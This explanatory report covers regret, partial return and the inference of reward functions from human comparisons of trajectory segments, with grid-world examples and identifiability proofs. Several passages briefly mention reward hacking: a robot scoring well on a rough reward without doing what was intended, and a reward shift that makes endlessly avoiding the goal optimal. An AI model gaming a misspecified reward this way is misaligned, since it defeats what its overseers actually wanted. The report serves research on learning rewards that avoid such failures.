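# Regret as a measure of suboptimal decisions and its use in inferring reward functions

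## Background: decision problems, return and the inference of rewards

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is the value an agent gives up by departing from the best available decisions. When the goal is known, regret measures how good the decisions were. It can also help infer an unstated goal. If people favour behaviour with low regret, an observer who collects enough of their choices can infer a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each step) that would explain them.

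The use of regret to infer reward functions is fairly recent. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people who compare two short clips of behaviour judge them by regret. Most earlier work had assumed that people judge by the reward accumulated during each clip. The two ideas sound similar and coincide in some tasks, but distinguishing them requires a few definitions, which can all be illustrated in a grid of nine cells.

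### A walk across nine cells

The grid has three rows and three columns, with a goal in the top right corner. At each step a walker moves one cell up, down, left or right and receives a reward of −1. The walk ends when the walker reaches the goal. Bumping into the outer wall also gives a reward of −1 and leaves the walker in place.

This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. It has a set of states (the nine cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action, a reward function (−1 per step) and a discount factor. Every move in the grid lands where the walker aimed it, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. On an icy floor, where the walker could slip, some would lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state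 depend only on the current state and action, not on how the walker got there.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards from some point until the end. A walker who takes a shortest path from the bottom left corner needs four steps and has a return of −4. A walker who picks one of the four moves at random at each step needs 27 steps on average from the same corner, so the random policy has an expected return of −27.

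The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44. The rest of the grid example uses γ = 1, which means no discounting, as Knox and colleagues do in most of their work. They are wary of assuming a lower value when the rewards come from human judgements, because nobody can observe a person's discount factor, and psychologists and economists have long found that people do not usually discount by a constant factor per step.

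The optimal value V*(s) is the expected future reward from state s if every decision from s onward is the best one. In the grid, it is minus the length of the shortest path from s to the goal.

| V* | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −2 | −1 | 0 (goal) |
| Middle | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −4 | −3 | −2 |

Nobody has to list every path to find these numbers. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states one step away:

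V*(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) V*(s′) }

Here r is the reward, p is the transition probability and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equation can be solved by starting from a guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If every cell in the grid starts at zero, the first sweep puts −1 in every cell but the goal, the second lowers the cells two or more steps from the goal to −2, and the fourth completes the table. The calculation is trivial for nine cells but not when the state is a camera image, and an observer who wants to infer rewards may have to solve the problem again for each candidate reward function.

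The optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each step gives a reward of −1, and V* is −2 in the centre cell. A step right from there leaves the agent one step from the goal, so its Q* is −2. A step left leaves the agent three steps from the goal, so its Q* is −4. The optimal advantage A*(s,a) is Q*(s,a) minus V*(s). It is 0 for the step right and −2 for the step left, which wastes one step and requires another to undo it. No action has a positive optimal advantage, because V*(s) is the highest Q* of any action in s.

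A segment is a short sequence of states and actions, often taken from a longer trajectory, and its partial return is the sum of its rewards. For example, consider two segments of two steps that both start in the centre. In one, the walker goes right and then up, into the goal. In the other, the walker goes left and then down, into the far corner. Both segments have a partial return of −2. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair, and they suspect that their readers will prefer the segment made of optimal moves. The advantage of each step is 0 on the way to the goal and −2 on the way to the corner. Segment regret is the negated sum of the advantages in a segment.

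Regret has other meanings in related fields. In the sense above, it is the loss relative to the best decision at each step, whether or not anyone feels anything about it. In the theory of repeated play, hindsight regret is the average gain a chooser would have made by playing the best single fixed action throughout. A commuter who takes a 20-minute road on seven days out of ten and a 30-minute road on the other three has a hindsight regret of 3 minutes a day. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the total instead of the average, and call a learner "no-regret" if its regret per step approaches zero over time. In economics and psychology, regret is an emotion. In 1982 Bell, and independently Loomes and Sugden, built a theory of choice in which people anticipate how they will feel if an option they turned down does better. This emotion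 depends on outcomes, so a sound bet that loses can cause a lot of regret, whereas a best action has zero regret in the first sense whatever the outcome. The transport researcher Caspar Chorus applied a related idea to travel choice. In random regret models, a traveller compares each route or mode with its rivals on attributes such as time and fare, and tends to pick the one with the least anticipated regret.

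### From behaviour back to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy under a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at closely related equations.

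The practical reason to infer a reward function is that a good one is hard to write by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. An engineer can write a rough reward for either task, but a robot that maximises it will often score well without doing what the engineer wanted.

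An observer of the grid who sees a walker go right, right, up, up might conclude that steps are costly and that reaching the top right corner ends the cost. But many other reward functions also fit this walk. Zero reward everywhere fits, since it makes every walk optimal. So does a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal, −1 for a bump into the wall and −2 for each step away, which replaces the rewards with the optimal advantages. Rawat and Rust describe the general pattern. For any function h of the state, adding γ times the expected h of the next state to each reward and subtracting the h of the present state leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

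A walker who maximises the advantages behaves like one with the true reward function only while the environment stays the same. Suppose we add a chute, so that a step left from the centre takes the walker straight to the goal. A walker with the true reward function takes the chute, for a return of −1 instead of −2. A walker who maximises the old advantages still goes right and up, because they include a penalty of 2 for stepping left. So a reward function can account for every observed choice and still lead to bad decisions in a new environment.

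One of the two kinds of evidence that observers use is the demonstration, a trajectory that someone produced while pursuing the goal. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips as demonstrations to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Researchers usually assume that demonstrators act optimally or nearly so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues object that people are often still learning while the data are collected, like a film-goer who samples a range of genres before settling on thrillers. People also cannot demonstrate some behaviours at all. Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling robots with many joints and bodies nothing like a human's.

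The other kind of evidence comes from showing a person, the labeler, two segments and asking which is better. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some methods that use these pairwise comparisons instead of plain trajectories as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning. The labeler needs to recognise when the task is done well, but need not be able to do it. It also matters little whose behaviour the segments show. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a third party compares the recorded trips of two drivers. The reward function inferred is the third party's, and the drivers may have wanted something entirely different.

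Knox and colleagues note that a flawless demonstration amounts to a statement that no other segment is better. It does not show which others are equally good. For example, six four-step paths lead from the bottom left corner to the goal, but demonstrating one of them does not reveal whether the other five are as short.

### Allowing for noisy choices

People make mistakes, and a model that assumed they never did would reject the correct reward function after a single wrong answer. Nearly everyone in the field therefore models choice as probabilistic. The standard rule is called Boltzmann or softmax in machine learning, multinomial logit in economics, and Luce-Shepard in psychology. Each option has a score f, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(f/τ), where the temperature τ sets the amount of noise. For the four moves from the centre cell, with Q* as the score and a temperature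 of 1, the rule gives probabilities of 44 per cent each for right and up, and 6 per cent each for left and down.

With only two options, dividing through by the first exponential turns the rule into a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(1 over 2) = exp(f₁/τ) / (exp(f₁/τ) + exp(f₂/τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f₁ − f₂)/τ))

With a difference of 2, the better option has a 98 per cent chance of being chosen at temperature τ = 0.5, 88 per cent at τ = 1 and 62 per cent at τ = 4. This chance approaches 100 per cent as the temperature falls towards zero, and 50 per cent as it becomes very high. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature, so Knox and colleagues mostly leave the temperature out. In other work, the rule includes a "rationality parameter" equal to 1/τ.

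Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat the chooser as fully optimal and attribute the apparent randomness to things that the chooser can see and the observer cannot. One early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning used nearly the same formula but treated the randomness as error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues caution that the rule describes an inability to optimise and is not by itself a model of someone who is learning.

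### The common recipe

The choice rule does not specify the score f. Defining f for segments gives a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function. Christiano and colleagues used the undiscounted partial return as the score, and their model became widely used.

The system runs three processes in parallel. In the first, a policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, while reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its predicted reward. In the second, a labeler compares pairs of video clips, each showing a one- to two-second segment of those trajectories. In the third, a neural network trains on all the comparisons so far to predict the reward of each step. The first process uses these predictions to adjust the policy.

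Training the network means minimising the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ { μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1) }

If the labeler preferred segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. These values are swapped if the labeler preferred segment 2, and both values are one half if the labeler judged the segments equally good. Pairs that the labeler could not compare are excluded from the data. Minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of the labeler's answers.

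The grid shows how this recipe can go wrong. Suppose a labeler sees the two segments from the centre cell and prefers the walk into the goal. Under the true reward function, both partial returns are −2, so P is one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Under the rival that uses advantages as rewards, the partial returns are 0 and −4, so P is 98 per cent and the loss is about 0.02. Minimising the loss therefore selects the rival, the same reward function that misses the chute. This happens because the recipe assumes that labelers choose by partial return, while this labeler cares where the walk is heading.

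Under the plain logistic rule, one accidental answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 can add about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the labeler answers at random, reasoning that people err at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. This limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

With this method, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to learn most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tried, without access to the true reward, from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback by non-experts. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which no reward function existed. Knox and colleagues list much later work that kept partial return as the score, including the work behind ChatGPT.

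Christiano and colleagues noted that comparisons were harder to interpret because the two segments in a pair generally began in different places, as they could not reset the environment to a state of their choosing. Partial return does not account for where a segment begins or ends. In the grid, a step from the cell beside the goal into the goal and a step into the far corner both score −1.

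## How to compute the regret of a trajectory segment

The regret of a single step compares the agent's prospects before and after it. If every action has a certain outcome, a table of optimal values is enough for the calculation. Before the step, an agent in state s can count on V*(s) by acting optimally. After the step, the agent has the reward r and can count on V*(s′) from the next state s′. The difference is the value lost:

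step regret = V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)]

In the nine-cell grid, bumping into the wall in the bottom left corner has a regret of −4 − (−1 − 4) = 1, because the walker uses a step but stays in the same cell.

### Adding up the steps

A segment of n steps runs from state s₀ to state sₙ, and its regret is the sum of its step regrets:

[V*(s₀) − r₀ − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − r₁ − V*(s₂)] + … + [V*(sₙ₋₁) − rₙ₋₁ − V*(sₙ)]

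Every value between the two ends appears twice, with a minus sign where one step finishes and a plus sign where the next begins. These pairs cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(s₀) − [partial return + V*(sₙ)]

So the regret of a deterministic segment depends on only three numbers, however long the segment is.

No cell in the nine-cell grid is more than four steps from the goal, so this longer example uses a corridor of eight cells, numbered from the left. The goal is in cell 8, and each step has the usual reward of −1. A walker in cell 3 is five steps from the goal.

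| Segment from cell 3 | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps right | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps left | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The walker who goes left needs nine steps in all to reach the goal instead of five, and the four extra steps account for the regret of 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates regret with a pair of segments that have these same partial returns and regrets.

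The value of the starting state matters when one agent begins in a worse position than another. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before a bad crash. Another clip begins with a crash imminent, and the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose, for illustration, that the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape −5. Suppose also that the first car can no longer avoid the crash when its clip ends, and that the second could not have done better than a scrape.

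The speeding car is about to crash, yet its partial return of 0 is higher than the escaping car's −5. Regret also accounts for the change in the best return each car can still achieve. For the speeding car, this falls from 0 to −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. For the escaping car, it rises from −5 to 0, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0.

Reversing the sign of the three-number formula gives the change in expected return:

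change in expected return = partial return + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

In the corridor, the change in expected return is 0 for the two steps right and −4 for the two steps left. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe this change as equivalent to regret when moves are deterministic. Strictly, it is the negative of regret, but a preference model that favours low regret gives the same probabilities as one that favours a high change in expected return. When moves have random outcomes, the change in expected return may no longer equal the negative of regret.

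### What chance does to the formula

Knox and colleagues use a simple gamble in one of their proofs. An agent makes a single choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability. Nothing happens afterwards, so the value of every end state is 0. The risky action's expected reward is (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5, so it is the better choice and V* at the start is 0.5.

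The three-number formula gives the wrong regret here. An agent who gambles and wins gets 0.5 − 11 = −10.5, one who gambles and loses gets 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5, and one who takes the safe action gets 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The two gamblers made the same decision but receive very different scores, and the one who lost has a much higher regret than the agent who took the safe action, even though gambling was the better choice.

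The problem is that r + V*(s′) describes the outcome that happened to occur, while the value of the decision is an average over all the outcomes that could have occurred. That average is Q*(s,a). The effect of chance on a step is therefore

luck = [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a)

For the gamble, it is 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 after a win and −10 − 0.5 = −10.5 after a loss. Adding the luck of each step to its regret removes the realised outcome from the formula:

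V*(s) − [r + V*(s′)] + [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

Summing over the segment gives the general definition, which holds with or without chance:

segment regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)] = −Σ A*(sₜ,aₜ)

Both outcomes of the gamble now have a regret of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. More generally, a segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, regardless of random outcomes.

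| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Partial return measures outcomes within the segment. Change in expected return also includes the change in the agent's prospects from the start of the segment to the end. Segment regret measures the quality of the decisions. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be the better decision, so the order of the regrets would reverse, but the order of the partial returns would stay the same.

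A poor decision can also turn out well. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) imagine two people who each buy a lottery ticket, only one of whom wins. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000. Buying is worth −1 on average and keeping the money is worth 0, so both buyers have a regret of 1. The change in expected return is 998 for the winner and −2 for the loser.

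### Separating decisions from luck

Pan and Schölkopf show that the return of any trajectory splits into three parts: the value of the start, the advantages of the agent's actions, which they call skill, and the effect of chance. They treat chance as a second agent, called nature, that picks the next state after each action. What this report calls luck is the advantage of nature's choice, extended to cover random rewards as well as random next states. Applied to a segment, with the optimal policy as the standard of comparison, their result becomes

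change in expected return = luck − segment regret

where luck is the total over the steps. Deterministic moves involve no luck, which is why the change in expected return is then exactly minus the regret.

The corridor illustrates this over several steps. If cell 5 is icy, each attempt to leave it costs 1 but fails half the time, leaving the walker in place. Cell 6 is two steps from the goal, so its value is −2. The value of cell 5 then satisfies V = −1 + ½(−2) + ½V, which gives V = −4, and cell 4 has a value of −5.

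A walker who starts in cell 4 and tries to go right twice makes two optimal decisions. If the walker does not slip, the segment ends in cell 6, and the change in expected return is −2 − 2 + 5 = 1. If the walker slips, the segment ends in cell 5, and the change is −2 − 4 + 5 = −1. The segment regret is 0 in both cases, and the change in expected return is due entirely to luck.

Luck averages to zero for any given action because Q* is already the average over that action's outcomes. Over many repetitions, an action's average change in expected return is therefore minus its regret. The gamble's two outcomes average to 0, and the safe action stays at −0.5. A labeler usually sees only one recorded run of each segment and so cannot rely on this averaging.

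The same fact connects the regret of segments to the regret of a whole policy, which is the optimal return minus the policy's expected return. When an agent follows the policy to the end, the step regrets add up, on average, to this difference. A random walk from the bottom left corner of the nine-cell grid therefore has an average regret of −4 − (−27) = 23.

### When regret and partial return agree

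Regret and partial return rank two segments alike if three conditions hold: moves are deterministic, both segments start in the same state, and both end in terminal states, where no further reward is available. The proof takes one line. The value of a terminal state is 0, so the three-number formula gives

regret(2) − regret(1) = [V*(s₀) − partial return(2)] − [V*(s₀) − partial return(1)] = partial return(1) − partial return(2)

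When two segments start in the same state and end in the same state, the one with the higher partial return has the lower regret, by the same margin. Since the logistic choice rule depends only on the difference in scores, the two preference models give identical probabilities. For example, a four-step walk from the bottom left corner of the nine-cell grid to the goal has a return of −4 and a regret of 0. A six-step walk between the same cells has a return of −6 and a regret of 2, so the two walks differ by 2 on both measures.

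Dropping any one of the conditions can break the agreement:

- **Different starts.** A walker beside the goal, in the top centre cell, goes left and then right twice to reach it. This walk has a return of −3 and a regret of 2. It beats the perfect four-step walk from the far corner on partial return and loses on regret.
- **Ends that are not terminal.** The two corridor segments start in the same cell and have the same partial return, but their regrets are 0 and 4.
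- **Chance.** All the segments in the gamble start in the same state and end with nothing more to gain. Partial return places the safe action between a win and a loss, while regret places it below both.

In the last case, change in expected return still agrees with partial return, because each entry in the table is the partial return minus 0.5. This agreement requires only that the segments start in the same state and end in terminal states, whether or not transitions are stochastic.

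The terminal condition is also stricter than necessary. If two segments end in the same state, the value of that state cancels even if it is not zero. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this. The researchers wanted simulated labelers to judge as people do and considered regret the better model of human judgement, but they could not compute it for their realistic tasks. They instead compared full trajectories with the same start and end states and used the sum of rewards.

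A drawback of this choice was that comparing two long trajectories gives little indication of which steps made the difference, and the researchers suspected that this explained some of the noise in their results. Short segments make it easier to assign credit to particular steps, but partial return and regret are also most likely to disagree over short segments.

If the segments start in the same state but end in different ones, the start value cancels, and the comparison depends only on each segment's partial return plus the value of its end state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) call this sum the bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They use the person's own estimate of the end state's value, which may be wrong.

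### With a discount factor

Discounting changes the calculation in two places. Q* now includes the discounted value of the next state, and each step's regret has a weight that depends on its position in the segment:

segment regret = Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)], with t running from 0 to n − 1

The same mistake therefore counts less the later it comes in the segment. At γ = 0.9, a mistake on the tenth step has 39 per cent of the weight of one on the first.

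With deterministic moves, the intermediate values still cancel, because the discount on the value at the end of one step matches the weight on the start of the next. The result is

segment regret = V*(s₀) − [Σ γᵗ rₜ + γⁿ V*(sₙ)]

In the original corridor, without ice, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 gives values of about −4.10 in cell 3, −2.71 in cell 5 and −5.22 in cell 1. Both two-step segments have a discounted partial return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The regret of the steps right is −4.10 + 1.9 + 0.81 × 2.71, which is still 0. The regret of the steps left is −4.10 + 1.9 + 0.81 × 5.22, or about 2.03, compared with 4 without discounting. The detour still adds four steps, but they come at the end of a nine-step walk, where discounting roughly halves their total penalty. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, and every step in the corridor has a reward of −1, so even walking away from the goal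 has no regret.

The special case from the previous section still holds with discounting if the segments end in terminal states. If they instead share a non-terminal end state, they must also have the same length, because otherwise their final values will be discounted differently.

### What the calculation requires

Computing a segment's partial return requires only the rewards of its steps. Computing its regret also requires the environment's transitions, the reward function for the rest of the environment, and the solution to the decision problem they define. The three-number formula uses only two optimal values, but these depend on states and actions outside the segment.

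A mistaken belief about the transitions can reverse the ranking of two segments, even though the recorded moves and rewards stay the same. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person watching a robot look for treasure in a grid. If the person believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, moving left may look like progress. In the corridor, such a link would lead from cell 1 to the goal in cell 8, so cell 3 would be three steps from the goal going left. The two steps left would then have a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the two steps right a regret of −3 − (−2 − 3) = 2.

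Solving the decision problem is often the hardest part. The realistic tasks in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* included setting pandemic restrictions from 312 continuous measurements and controlling a patient's insulin over 5,760 steps. The researchers found regret "exceedingly difficult and computationally expensive" to compute in such settings, even though they had the true reward function, which someone inferring a reward function lacks.

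Regret can be approximated, but the approximation may measure something else. Researchers who design training curricula for agents often want to select the environments where an agent's policy has the most regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that they use proxies in complex environments because computing exact regret requires the optimal policy. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the proxies it examined correlated with the agent's success rate and not with regret. This finding concerns whole policies, but a method that estimates segment regret also depends on how well it estimates the optimal values.

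A labeler who judges by regret faces a similar problem. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) argue in *SP3O* that people who do not know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate regret, and propose that labelers instead judge a segment's prospects under the policy they are watching. Knox and colleagues assume only that people can recognise optimal and suboptimal behaviour, which does not require calculating any values. They accept that this assumption is less realistic where the labeler has little expertise.

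## Choosing between regret and cumulative reward as the model of preferences

Partial return and regret can both serve as the score in the logistic choice rule from the background section. With logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the two preference models are:

partial return model: P(1 over 2) = logistic(partial return(1) − partial return(2))

regret model: P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret(2) − regret(1))

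The regret model subtracts in the opposite order because lower regret is better. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues write both models as one formula, in which a segment's score is the sum of a quantity g over its steps. The formula gives the partial return model if g is the reward and the regret model if g is the optimal advantage.

The two segments from the centre of the nine-cell grid have equal partial returns, so the partial return model gives the walk into the goal a probability of logistic(0) = 0.5 of being preferred. That walk has a regret of 0 and the other segment has a regret of 4, so the regret model gives the walk a probability of logistic(4), or about 0.98.

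With deterministic moves, the regret model adds one term to the partial return model:

regret(2) − regret(1) = [partial return(1) − partial return(2)] + [change in V*(1) − change in V*(2)]

The change in V* is the optimal value of a segment's last state minus that of its first. In the grid, the two segments have equal partial returns, so the difference between them comes entirely from the change in V*. V* rises by 2 on the walk into the goal and falls by 2 on the walk into the corner.

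If the only reward in a chess game comes at the end, any two clips from the middle of the game also have equal partial returns. The partial return model then predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, even if one shows a player giving away a queen. Knox and colleagues list chess, go and football among the domains where the two models make different predictions, along with tasks where the aim is to finish quickly.

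In the example of the car and the brick wall, the partial return model with the previous section's illustrative rewards predicts that labelers will pick the speeding car, which is driven worse, 99 per cent of the time. The regret model predicts that they will almost never pick it. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers will prefer the escaping car. An observer who assumes partial return can explain that preference only by giving a scrape a higher reward than a stretch of driving without contact.

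In *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox compares choosing a preference model to interpreting head movements. Shaking your head in reply to "Take your car for an oil change?" means no in most countries, but yes in Bulgaria. An observer with the wrong model of what the gesture means will misinterpret even a clear answer.

Which model people follow is an empirical question, and regret predicted the choices of Knox and colleagues' labelers better than cumulative reward did. The models also differ in how much a labeler's choices would reveal about the reward function if the labeler followed the model exactly, and that can be determined by proof, without data.

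### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Suppose a labeler follows one of the preference models and compares every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, each pair an unlimited number of times. An observer who knows the model then looks for a reward function and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss on these answers. The model is identifiable if, for every environment and segment length, every solution has the same set of optimal policies as the labeler's reward function. The rewards themselves may differ.

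Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable:

1. The labeler's own reward function reproduces the choice probabilities for every pair. With unlimited answers, no reward function can have a lower loss, and any other solution must reproduce the same probabilities.
2. The regret model gives the segment with less regret a probability above 0.5, and gives exactly 0.5 if the regrets are equal. The probabilities therefore determine the ranking of all segments by regret.
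3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Following an optimal policy always produces such segments, so they occupy the top of the ranking.
4. Every optimal action occurs in some top-ranked segment, namely one that begins with that action and continues optimally. No suboptimal action occurs in any of them. The top of the ranking therefore contains every optimal action in every state, and nothing else.
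5. A policy is optimal exactly when it takes only these actions. The labeler's reward function and the inferred one produce the same ranking, so they have the same optimal policies.

The nine-cell grid has 32 one-step segments, four from each cell other than the goal. Twelve are steps towards the goal. These have a regret of 0, so they rank highest, and together they make up every shortest path to the goal. Ten are bumps into the wall, with a regret of 1, and ten are steps away from the goal, with a regret of 2. All 32 segments have the same partial return, −1, so a labeler who judged by partial return would be equally likely to prefer either segment in any pair, and the goal's location could not be inferred from the answers.

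The proof uses only the ranking, so it does not depend on the logistic function. It also holds for a labeler who never makes a mistake, and for one whose mistakes follow some other known pattern, as long as the labeler prefers the segment with less regret more than half the time.

### Where partial return fails

Knox and colleagues prove that the partial return model is not identifiable when labelers make no mistakes, when episode length depends on the agent's behaviour, or when segments have only one step.

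The gamble from the previous section, in which the better action depends on the size of the prize, is one counterexample for labelers who make no mistakes.

| Prize | Better action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, safe, loss | Win and loss tied, then safe |
| 9 | Safe | Win, safe, loss | Safe, then win and loss tied |

A labeler who judges by partial return gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11. An observer could therefore infer a prize of 9 when the true prize is 11, fit every answer and recommend the wrong action. The answers show the order of the outcomes, but a decision about risk also depends on how far apart they are. Scoring segments by the change in expected return would not help, because that score includes luck.

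The same failure can occur in a deterministic task. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly in one step, with a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and worse if each has a reward of −6. In both cases, a labeler who compares single steps by their reward ranks each step of the detour above the direct exit. A two-step segment would include the whole detour, but Knox and colleagues explain how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length.

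When episodes can vary in length, the partial return model fails even if the labeler's mistakes follow the logistic rule. Adding a constant c to every reward adds nc to the partial return of every n-step segment, and the added terms cancel when the two segments being compared are equally long. In the grid, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. The choice probabilities stay the same, but the best policy becomes avoiding the goal and collecting rewards forever.

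Regret does change. At γ = 0.9, a walker who collects a reward of 1 per step forever has a return of 10. Stepping into the goal gives 1 and ends the walk, so the regret of that step rises from 0 under the original rewards to 9.

With one-step segments, the discount factor does not affect choices by partial return, because discounting begins only at the second step. Suppose one action gives 2 and ends the episode, while another gives 0 and leads to a step that gives 3. Waiting is the better choice at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 2.7, but not at γ = 0.5, where it is worth 1.5. A labeler who chooses by partial return compares only the single-step rewards 3, 2 and 0, so the choice probabilities are the same for both values of γ. The regret of taking the 2 is 0.7 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0.5, so the probabilities under regret change with γ. Knox and colleagues point out that fine-tuning large language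 models, the most influential use of learning from comparisons, relies on one-step segments.

### What partial return needs to succeed

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that choices by partial return with logistic noise determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above because the two rest on different assumptions.

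Skalse and colleagues take the discount factor as given and let the labeler compare segments of different lengths, including empty ones. Comparing one step with no step reveals whether the step's reward is positive or negative, so adding a constant to the reward would change the labeler's answers.

Their result also depends on the labeler making mistakes, because the error rate depends on how far apart two scores are. In the gamble, a labeler at temperature 1 would pick the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. An observer who knew the error rate could work out the prize. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than flawless ones, as Skalse and colleagues note.

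They also caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. At temperature 1, an observer would need tens of thousands of comparisons of a single pair to tell the two prizes apart, and a labeler who pressed the wrong button once in a thousand times would obscure the difference. A noisier labeler would make the task easier. At temperature 10, the safe action would beat a win in 25 per cent of comparisons with a prize of 11 and in 29 per cent with a prize of 9. Knox and colleagues still call the reliance on noise an "undesirable crutch", because the noise is often meant to represent human error.

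Comparisons between distributions do not need noise. The labeler compares the safe action with an even chance of the prize or the loss, rather than with a recorded win or loss. The labeler's answer changes when the prize falls below 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons, made over complete trajectories, leave only ambiguities that do not affect which policies are optimal. However, the labeler has to judge a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which are harder to show than a clip.

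A fixed horizon removes the problem of the added constant, because when all episodes from a given state last equally long, the constant raises every policy's return by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues modified their tasks to have a fixed horizon, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had justified this practice as a remedy for the problem.

Another remedy is to let segments continue after the episode ends, in an "absorbing" state where nothing happens and every reward is 0. A three-step segment that reaches the goal on its first step then has a partial return of −1, compared with −3 for one that never reaches it. If each step gave +1 instead of −1, the scores would be 1 and 3, so the labeler's preference would reverse. In his talk, Knox therefore limits the failure to pairs of equal length without steps in the absorbing state. In grid-world experiments, Knox and colleagues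 found that the partial return model performed far worse without these steps, while the regret model did not need them.

This remedy assumes that labelers think the time after an episode has no value. But they may think a robot that finishes early can go on to do something else useful.

### What the regret result assumes

The proof for regret is also demanding, because it needs comparisons that cover every state and action. In the task that Knox and colleagues gave to human labelers, the three-step segments alone form nearly 30 million pairs, but the final dataset contains 1,812 comparisons. Identifiability limits what a method could learn from unlimited data, but it is no guide to how much a method will learn from a dataset of this size.

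Both models also assume that a labeler can rank any two segments. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails when objectives conflict. If one segment shows a faster drive and another a safer one, a careful labeler may consider neither better. Researchers commonly discard such pairs, but the proof needs every pair. Drago and colleagues instead treat "incomparable" as an informative answer and infer a separate reward for each objective.

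The regret model also requires a labeler who recognises optimal behaviour. If the labeler misunderstands the environment, for example by believing that the corridor wraps around, the observer recovers the actions that the labeler believes are optimal. The alternative model of Assmus and colleagues requires the labeler to understand only the transitions that occur under the policy being shown.

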